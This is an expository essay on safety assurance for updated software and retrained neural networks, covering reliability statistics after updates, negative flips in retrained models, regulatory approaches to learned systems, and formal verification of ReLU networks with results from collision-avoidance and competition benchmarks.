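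With a prior probability of 82%, a fleet that has driven a million miles without an accident can drive another million. To look 100 times further ahead than the record, the assessor must already be about 95% sure that the system has no dangerous faults, so the record adds almost nothing. (If the fleet is growing, it also uses up the permitted distance sooner.)

Bishop and colleagues think such beliefs are plausible for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, especially if a simple and well-verified safety monitor can stop them. They expect little such prior confidence for a car that relies on machine learning in ordinary traffic. For those cars, they suggest starting from confidence that the pfd is very low, rather than zero. This works only for a short initial period unless other evidence keeps improving the bound. A single accident would destroy the confidence. If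 the initial confidence was too high, other road users bear the risk until the company discovers the mistake.

Software updates are a serious problem for bootstrapping because it assumes a constant probability of failure. If a company releases a new version every month and discards the old record each time, the confidence horizon keeps returning to zero. Bishop and colleagues suggest that old evidence could still count if the company convincingly showed that each update did not reduce safety, but they had not yet combined their method with no-worse-than claims. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It describes a method that uses both operation before a change and prior confidence that there are no faults, and can strengthen claims when there is little data from after the change.

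### From winter to summer

The same question arises when the environment changes instead of the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In their example, difficult situations such as rain and poor visibility make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. They therefore assume 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to support a weaker claim, that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.

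They report that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 successful summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it remains uncertain whether summer is no worse than winter.

The exact exchange rate needs some caution because the reported worst case, 84.4% confidence, is not the lowest possible. The stated beliefs are consistent with an 80% chance that the summer failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. With no winter record, 200 successful summer scenarios would then give only 82.7% confidence. The 90% is also an assumption. Fewer rainy journeys make it more plausible, but it is not derived from the 14% and 9% figures, and summer might bring more cyclists.

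Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Their result therefore does not show that 1,000 scenarios run on an old version can substitute for 120 run on a new one.

### What could justify a value of *c*?

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had quantified the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one, although they thought it might be feasible. For a bug fix, they suggested that 0.5 would be cautious, since programmers who try to remove faults succeed more often than they make things worse. This reasoning does not extend to an update that only adds a function. Such an update repairs nothing, so the new version is no worse only if it introduces no regressions.

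The design of the change can provide a stronger argument. Suppose engineers add an independent monitor that can also shut down the reactor, and leave the original system unchanged. The new arrangement should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed, so its pfd cannot be higher, whatever the operational profile. The remaining doubt is whether the monitor interferes with the original system. Similarly, if engineers have proved that two versions behave identically, *c* is their confidence in the assumptions of the proof.

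If an update replaces one component, the assessor may be able to assess the parts separately. Popov (2013), in *Bayesian reliability assessment of legacy safety-critical systems*, combines the record of the unchanged part with evidence about the new component. The model also includes the interface between them, which can fail even if both parts work. In the paper's artificial examples, this approach often, but not always, gave more accurate predictions than treating the system as a single unit.

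A company could also look at its own history. Salako and colleagues recommend asking how often fixes to similar systems, under similar approval procedures, have reduced reliability. If none of the last ten updates reduced it, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods gives a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, that the next one won't either. But it is hard to know that none of them did, because a regression can stay hidden for a long time.

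Regression results can raise *c*, but developers cannot calculate *c* from them alone. Suppose that, out of every 100 updates, 90 are no worse than the version they replace and ten are worse. The regression suite passes all 90 harmless updates and catches eight of the ten harmful ones. Of the 92 updates that pass, 90 are harmless, so *c* rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If the suite catches only two of the harmful updates, *c* rises to just 0.92. The developers therefore need to know how often updates do harm and what share of the harmful ones their tests catch. They know only about the regressions that the tests found or that later caused failures in service, so they will tend to overestimate that share.

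Tests chosen at random from the operational profile are more useful because they can go directly into the calculation as the new version's *n* successful demands. An assessor who also uses them to justify a higher *c* counts the same evidence twice.

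## Why retrained neural networks do not fit the standard methods

Suppose a car's camera network misses pedestrians in falling snow. Its developers add thousands of labelled snow pictures to the training data and retrain the network. Before release, they would like to work out what the change affects, keep the evidence for everything else and choose which tests to rerun, as the oil-pressure developers did.

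### The conventional steps applied to a retraining

In an impact analysis of this update, nearly all of the network's weights would count as edited. A made-up detector with only two weights shows how this can cause problems. It receives two numbers for each object, one for contrast with the background and one for how upright the object is. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds 1.2. Both weights start at 1, and retraining on snow pictures changes them to 0.6 and 1.4.

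| Object | Contrast | Uprightness | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in clear weather | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.70, detected | 1.74, detected |
| Adult in snow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.10, missed | 1.38, detected |
| Crouching child in clear weather | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.30, detected | 1.10, missed |

The retrained detector detects the adult in snow but no longer detects the child in clear weather. Keeping the old weights and lowering the threshold to 1.05 would have caught all three, perhaps with more false alarms. But training only reduces errors on the examples it uses, and if few of them show crouching children, there is little to direct it towards that solution.

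An engineer could foresee this problem in a network with two weights, but not in one with millions of weights and intermediate results that have no agreed meaning. Tracing requirements through the code does not help, because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. The engineer can therefore conclude from the impact analysis only that any output of the network may have changed.

Tracing which parts of the system a change affects is still useful outside the network. Retraining usually leaves the number of calculations the same, so most timing and memory results remain valid. Evidence for software that never uses the network's output also remains valid. The braking software uses that output and needs checking again even if nobody edited its code, because its developers may have tuned it to the old network's mistakes.

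Test selection does not help with a retrained network. If the weights are in a separate data file, the old and new programs have identical text, so Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selects no tests. Its guarantee does not cover this case, because it holds only if nothing except the code changes. If the developers treat the weights as part of the program, every test of the network uses the changed weights, so the algorithm selects them all.

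The guarantee also requires the old version to have passed every test, and no realistic pedestrian detector labels every picture correctly. Developers can usually rerun the whole set of pictures, but they have to judge the result by an overall score instead of expecting every test to pass.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve and says very little. The core of a simple network is a loop like this:

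```
for each unit:
    total = bias + sum(weight * input)
    if (total > 0) output = total
    else output = 0
```

A single photograph runs every statement. Some units will almost certainly have positive totals and others negative ones, so the decision comes out both ways. As it contains only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC, the measure for the most critical aviation software. A photograph of an empty road could therefore give complete coverage without testing whether the network can detect a pedestrian. (Researchers have proposed counting the units that a test activates instead.)

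### Training data in place of a specification

Engineers can state the oil-pressure requirement in one sentence and test the software against it. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is much less precise, because it leaves open whether to include a person in a wheelchair, a pair of legs visible under a van or a life-size figure on a poster. Engineers can settle such cases in a written definition, but they still need the network because they cannot write a rule for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

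Developers of a neural network supply labelled pictures instead of a written specification, using some for training and others as the test oracle. A wrong label is like an error in a specification, and a situation missing from the pictures is like a missing requirement. When developers add pictures of snow and retrain the network, they change the specification and the program at the same time.

The aviation regulator EASA (2026) warned that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking general requirements down into detailed ones. It considers the behaviour inseparable from the data and the learning process, so it wants controls on how developers collect, select and label the data. For a sensor that relies on machine learning, the safety-case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) similarly combine results from real and simulated trials with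 evidence about how the developers built the sensor, including whether the data were adequate.

Engineers can also write a requirement as a rate, such as "miss at most one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight". Testers can check such a requirement with the statistical methods used for other software. But two versions of a network can both meet it while missing different pedestrians.

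### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. Suppose that developers try both versions of a network on the same 10,000 inputs, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
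| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The network makes 100 fewer errors overall, but half of its remaining 400 errors are new. The *negative flip rate* is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Some researchers divide by the 9,500 inputs that the old version got right, which gives 2.1%. The two definitions differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

If the inputs are a random sample from the operational profile, these rates estimate the terms in the earlier formula for an update. The probability of a wrong answer goes from 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.04, and the negative flip rate estimates P(broken), the probability of a regression. Measuring P(broken) directly is an advantage, but the size of the test set limits how small a probability the developers can demonstrate. Even if they found no negative flips in 10,000 random inputs, they could claim with 95% confidence only that P(broken) is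 below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. To claim that it is below 10⁻⁶, they would need about three million labelled inputs with no negative flips. If they had also used those inputs to choose between several retrained networks, they would need fresh ones for the claim.

The total also does not show how serious the errors are. If the 300 corrected errors involve distant pedestrians on the pavement and the 200 new ones involve children stepping out between parked cars, the retrained network is more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors overall.

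### How common they are

Negative flips occur even when developers make no deliberate changes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of image classifier twice on the same photographs, which belong to 1,000 categories. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but replacing the first with the second caused negative flips on 6.44% of the test images. Training starts from random weights, and different runs can reach similar accuracy while making different mistakes.

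In an experiment closer to an ordinary update, Yan and colleagues trained an old network on half of the photographs in each category and a new one on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of images were negative flips, meaning the old network classified them correctly and the new one did not. Negative flips still occurred when they started the new network from the old weights instead of random ones.

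Language models behave in the same way. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model, on seven classification tasks. Retraining with different random choices caused negative flips on 4.31% of inputs on average. In a task that involved judging whether two questions mean the same thing, moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of inputs flipped from right to wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that regressions accounted for up to three in ten of an updated model's errors.

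More recent evidence comes from Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared successive versions of small, freely downloadable language models released between 2023 and 2025. This table gives some of their results on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro):

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Correct answers lost |
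|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MATH | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |

The Mistral update lost more than half of the old version's correct answers, yet overall accuracy rose. Some of these losses are less serious than they look, particularly on multiple-choice questions, because a weak model gets many answers right by guessing.

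None of these experiments involved a safety-critical system, and their percentages would be a poor forecast for one. An updated model cannot have more negative flips than errors, so a network that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs has a negative flip rate of at most 0.1%. A camera also records the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and failing to detect the pedestrian in one of them need not cause an accident. The experiments do show that higher average accuracy is weak evidence that an update introduced no regressions.

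If developers could predict which inputs would flip, they could concentrate their checks there, as impact analysis lets them do with ordinary code. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including low confidence, meaning the model gave its own answer a low probability. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than another input, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on only the questions the old model had answered correctly. Nobody knows which questions those are when the model is in service, and on the full set the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Other signs did better on some programming and mathematics tasks, but none worked well everywhere.

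### Methods that reduce negative flips

The main remedy is *distillation*, in which developers train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Ordinary distillation copies mistakes as well as correct answers. Yan and colleagues therefore developed *focal distillation*, which puts more weight on the examples that the old model got right. For each training example, it adds to the usual error measure a penalty proportional to

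(1 + 5*r*) × (distance between the old and new outputs)

where *r* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Moving away from a correct answer therefore costs six times as much as moving the same distance from a wrong one.

They also tried *ensembles*, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. Averaging cancels out some of the accidental differences between training runs. These are the results for the classifier they trained twice:

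| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old version got right, without imitation | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips but slightly reduced accuracy. The ensembles did better, but they need 16 times as much computation. The old version also has to be an ensemble, so a company cannot use this method to repair an update to a single network already in service.

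The results for BERT were less consistent. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same model, their version of distillation reduced negative flips by 31% on average, while ensembles of five reduced them by 56%. When they moved to the larger model, distillation reduced them by 36% and ensembles by 21%. But distillation also increased negative flips on some tasks. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the retrained model's negative flip rate from 3.56% to 4.32%. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on their own task.

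A company can also average the weights of the old and new models, which *RAGFlip* (2026) describes as a way to reduce flips while keeping some of the improvement. Or it can keep both models and send the riskiest inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu sent 10% of inputs to the old model in three cases. Only one showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. In the other two, this lost roughly as many correct new answers as it repaired flips.

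Developers can avoid most of the problem if the update only needs to make a model more cautious. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes leaving the answering model unchanged and adding a veto that can replace an answer with a refusal. The updated system cannot give a new wrong answer, but it may refuse a question it used to answer correctly. The researchers set the veto's threshold on separate images to limit these refusals. The method suits a system that can safely decline to answer, which a car's pedestrian detector usually cannot.

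Like accuracy, a model's *robustness* can regress after an update. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters the input. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to this property. An updated model can lose robustness on particular inputs, so a team that compares the versions only on unaltered pictures may miss the regression.

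### The case for certifying a frozen network

Some engineers object that neural networks are less unusual than this suggests. Once developers freeze the weights, a network is ordinary deterministic software that gives the same output for the same input, provided the hardware and the order of arithmetic stay the same. Its code is short and has few branches, and its running time is usually easy to predict. Engineers can use established methods to show that the aircraft or medical device runs exactly the network they tested.

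This argument is strongest for narrow functions. A network that processes each image separately and stores nothing between images fits the assumptions of statistical testing better than an operating system does. If testers can collect images that represent real use, they can estimate the network's failure rate without understanding its weights.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a neural network product that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. It decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images. Its algorithm was locked, so it did not learn from new patients. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. A network can therefore be authorised to make a medical decision, but missing about one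 in eight patients with more than mild disease is acceptable only because the function is limited and patients can be screened again. The trial evidence falls far short of demonstrating the failure rates required of flight controls.

A frozen network still has no complete specification, and its test results cover only that version. Some companies cannot keep the weights fixed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products depend on a language model run by another company, which may update it outside the product maker's control.

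### Rules for learned systems

Aviation regulators are starting with systems that stop learning before they enter service. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to 120magl, a drone website, they exclude systems that learn in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The rules would therefore not cover a network that directly controlled an airliner's elevators.

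The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is due to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

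EASA's conference paper calls for configuration control (keeping track of exactly which version is in use) and for evidence on data, performance and robustness. It also calls for an explanation of how operators will detect a decline in performance after release. It does not set out a special procedure for retraining, but a developer who retrains a network would have to produce much of this evidence again.

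Two industry documents take a similar approach. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have drafted a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The drafts mainly cover models trained from labelled examples before they enter service. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It calls for developers to manage datasets through their own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance, and to keep reassessing the safety argument after release. After retraining with snow pictures, developers would therefore have to review the dataset as well as the new network.

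The FDA has gone further in allowing for planned retraining. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without applying for approval each time. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of the intended changes, which must keep the device within its approved use.
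2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might plan to retrain it for a second type of camera. The plan would state which images to collect and how accurate the new version must be, including on images from the original camera. If the new version did not meet these requirements, the maker would keep the old one in service. The plan would not cover retraining the system to detect a different disease.

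The guidance also covers changes that a device makes automatically, so it does not rule out learning in service. But the maker has to specify the permitted changes and the tests beforehand, which excludes a device whose changes are limited only by the data it receives.

How well such a plan protects patients depends on its acceptance criteria. The update with 200 negative flips would pass under a plan that required only higher overall accuracy. A stricter plan could also limit negative flips, with a separate and much lower limit for patients who would lose their sight without treatment.

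## Formal verification of neural networks and what it can prove

Developers can count negative flips only among the inputs they try. A formal proof could also cover the inputs they haven't tried, as it can for ordinary code, because a network with frozen weights is a fixed mathematical function. Engineers choose a set of inputs and a property of the output, and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the set. If the claim is false, the verifier may find a *counterexample*, an input in the set whose output lacks the property.

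Most verifiers handle networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Everything else in such a network is multiplication and addition, so without the ReLUs the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and its largest possible value would be easy to find.

### A network with two units

This network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

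y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two sensors' readings of the same pressure, and that y, which measures how far they disagree, must never exceed 1.5. The simplest verifier works out a range for each quantity in turn:

1. x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This method, called *bound propagation*, cannot prove a false claim, because the true value always lies inside the calculated range. Here, however, it fails to prove a true claim because the ranges do not record that one difference is the negative of the other. That relationship makes it impossible for both differences to equal 1, as they would have to for y to reach 2.

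Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

*Branch and bound* automates this reasoning. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole input set. If they are too loose, it picks a unit and splits the inputs into those that switch the unit on and those that leave it off. It keeps splitting the unsolved cases until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. Each unit can double the number of cases, so ten units may require 1,024 cases and 300 units about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because many units stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set.

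Tighter bounds also reduce the splitting. Instead of a bare range, a verifier can keep a formula in terms of the inputs. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Adding this limit for both units gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

so the verifier proves that y is at most 1 without splitting anything. In deeper networks, the gaps between these lines and the true values accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split cases again.

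### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how hard the general problem is. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since anyone can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of logic puzzles, and nobody has a method that solves all of those quickly. Their proof builds logic out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

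1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such pieces, they could turn any puzzle in the family into a network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle. This is a statement about the worst case, and networks trained for real tasks may be much easier.

They tried their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The system's developers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table, totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" (no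 turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice at some point between them. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (a low score is good) | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
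| If it is directly ahead, in a first range of conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If it is far above or below, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| If it is far above or below and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

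The verifier needed to check far fewer cases than the worst-case figure. For the first property, its longest chain of nested splits averaged 47 of the 300 units. The counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant aircraft, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong.

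A proof that the network advises "strong right" covers only the network's output. Whether turning right prevents the collision depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other aircraft does. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that can analyse a network together with a mathematical model of the vehicle it controls, and uses ACAS Xu and a car's adaptive cruise control as test cases. A proof about the network and vehicle together can support a claim about collisions, but only if the model of the vehicle is accurate.

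### Results from the 2026 competition

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has since become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45, not counting start-up. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2017, but the methods are also much better. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds, which it calculates on a graphics processor.

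The table gives the best result on several of the competition's tasks. Where the time limit varied, it gives the average.

| Task | Numbers in the input | Weights | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 100% |
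| Small images in 100 categories | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Small images in 200 categories | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 89% |
| Larger photographs (VGG16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 100% |

The last row shows that large networks are not always hard to verify. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change, so most units could not switch on or off. The results for small images somewhat understate how often verification succeeds, because the organisers of those tasks left out images that a simple method could already verify.

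α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, but nearly a third of the problems involved tiny networks that classify sentences from 30 numbers. A problem also counts as solved if the tool finds a counterexample, as α,β-CROWN did in 1,182 cases. It solved 36 of the 45 problems on recognising traffic signs, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the 45.

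Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that a verifier can compute tight bounds on its outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe several networks trained in this way to sort small images into ten categories. One was right on 84% of test images. For 66%, a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. Training a network to withstand changes of up to 8, which are still barely visible, reduced these figures to 57% and 35%. On a selection of verification problems from these networks, weighted towards the hardest, the best tool solved 63% with an average time limit of six minutes.

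### Sets of images that nobody can define

Engineers can write precise properties for a collision-avoidance network because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. For a camera network, they can define "every image in which no colour value differs from this photograph by more than 2" with a pair of inequalities for each value. But they cannot define "every image of a pedestrian", because they do not know how to write a rule that identifies pedestrians from pixel values. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem of specifying what a network should do "at most partially solved".

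Specifications are a worse problem for neural networks than for ordinary code. A specification for an operating system may contain mistakes, but engineers can at least write one that covers the behaviour they care about.

Researchers have partly worked around the gap by using a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one of the competition's tasks, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier treats the generator and a network that estimates distance as a single network with five inputs. Engineers can then check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance throughout a small range of distances and surroundings. The best tools solved 20 of the task's 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. In a similar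 task, involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, several tools solved all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs.

These proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce a picture of low sun reflected from a wet road, the proofs do not apply to that situation. Engineers still have to test whether the generated pictures match what a real camera records.

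### What a local robustness proof leaves out

Most of the competition's image problems concern *local robustness*. Given one photograph, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image very close to it. If each of 3,072 colour values can rise or fall by up to 2, there are up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, such images. They all look the same to a person, but there are far too many to test.

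Suppose a verifier proves this for a photograph of a child crossing a road. If the camera moves slightly left, a pixel at the edge of the child's dark coat may show bright sky, changing its value by 150 instead of 2. The new photograph is then outside the set, so the proof does not apply. One competition task covers camera movement in photographs of indoor objects, but its input sets correspond to movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

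The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the network wrongly classifies the child as a post, a verifier may be able to prove that it does so for all 10²¹⁴⁷ images. Engineers avoid this by starting from correctly labelled photographs, so the proof depends on the labels just as a test does.

Proofs of robustness for test photographs do not cover photographs that the car has not yet taken. A team could prove robustness for 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs and infer statistically that it could do the same for about 90% of future ones. Like any other estimate from testing, this inference requires the test photographs to be a random sample from the operational profile.

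Local proofs are still useful for finding fragile behaviour. Katz and colleagues examined five inputs to a collision-avoidance network. For one input, they proved that the advice could not change within a distance of 0.025, but they found a counterexample within 0.05. Developers could add such counterexamples to the training data. After an update, a local proof can also rule out negative flips close to a given test photograph, provided that the old network was correct in that region. An ordinary test would reveal a flip only on the photograph itself.

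### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs it rounds the result of each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs. The verified model and the deployed network may therefore classify the same input differently when the scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are almost equal.

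Ladner and colleagues had to deal with this when they judged the competition. They reran every reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, they gave points to the tool that reported it but did not count the counterexample as evidence against a rival tool that had claimed a proof. They point out that their own reference run also involved rounding, so other software might classify such cases differently.

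A safety margin gives some protection against rounding errors. In the two-unit example, the verifier proved a limit of 1 and the requirement was 1.5, so rounding could break the requirement only if it changed the output by more than 0.5. A verifier can also account for rounding in its calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Developers often round the weights further, to 8 or 16 bits, to make the network run faster. This produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

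Verifiers also have bugs. At the competition, one tool returned 955 wrong or unsupported answers, partly because of a last-minute fault in how it wrote out counterexamples. Two others returned 94 and 58, while α,β-CROWN returned one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answers and penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 problems about small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, a tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have been right, but the designers of that task had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the task may not expose faulty verifiers.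 The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq and Lean do for proofs about code.

### Proofs after retraining

Suppose that retraining strengthens the weights inside both units of the example from 1 to 1.2:

y = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 1.2x₂) + ReLU(1.2x₂ − 1.2x₁)

The old proof does not cover the new network, but its split into two cases still works. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1.2. The other case gives the same limit, so the new network also meets the requirement of 1.5. Reusing the split saves the verifier from calculating the simple bound for the whole set, which is too high at 2.4, and then having to choose a split.

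*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses an old proof to verify a changed network. IVAN records the old proof as a tree of cases, removes the splits that did little to tighten the bounds, and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. In the paper's small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the pruned tree takes three.

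An unsuitable split can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof, because IVAN recalculates the bounds for the new network in every case. In real retraining, the weights change by different amounts, so an old split may help less than it did before. If only the first unit's weight on x₁ had risen to 1.2, the inputs x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.95 would switch on both units, and knowing which input was larger would no longer guarantee that one unit was off.

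In most tests of IVAN, the researchers rounded the networks' weights to 8 or 16 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to 1.7. The researchers also changed every weight at random to see how large an update the method could tolerate. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast on all five networks. With changes of 5%, it took nearly twice as long as a fresh proof on one network, and with 10%, it was slower on four of the five. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% test harsher than typical rounding or fine-tuning. But retraining from new random weights would probably be much worse, because a unit in the new network may not have the same function as its counterpart in the old one.

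If an update changes only the last layer, the amount its weights can change while the old split still proves the property can be calculated in advance. For a single output, this limit is the old proof's margin divided by the largest possible size of the vector of values entering that layer. In the original example, the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. One unit always outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the largest size is 1. The two last-layer weights could therefore change by up to 0.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new pairs of weights.

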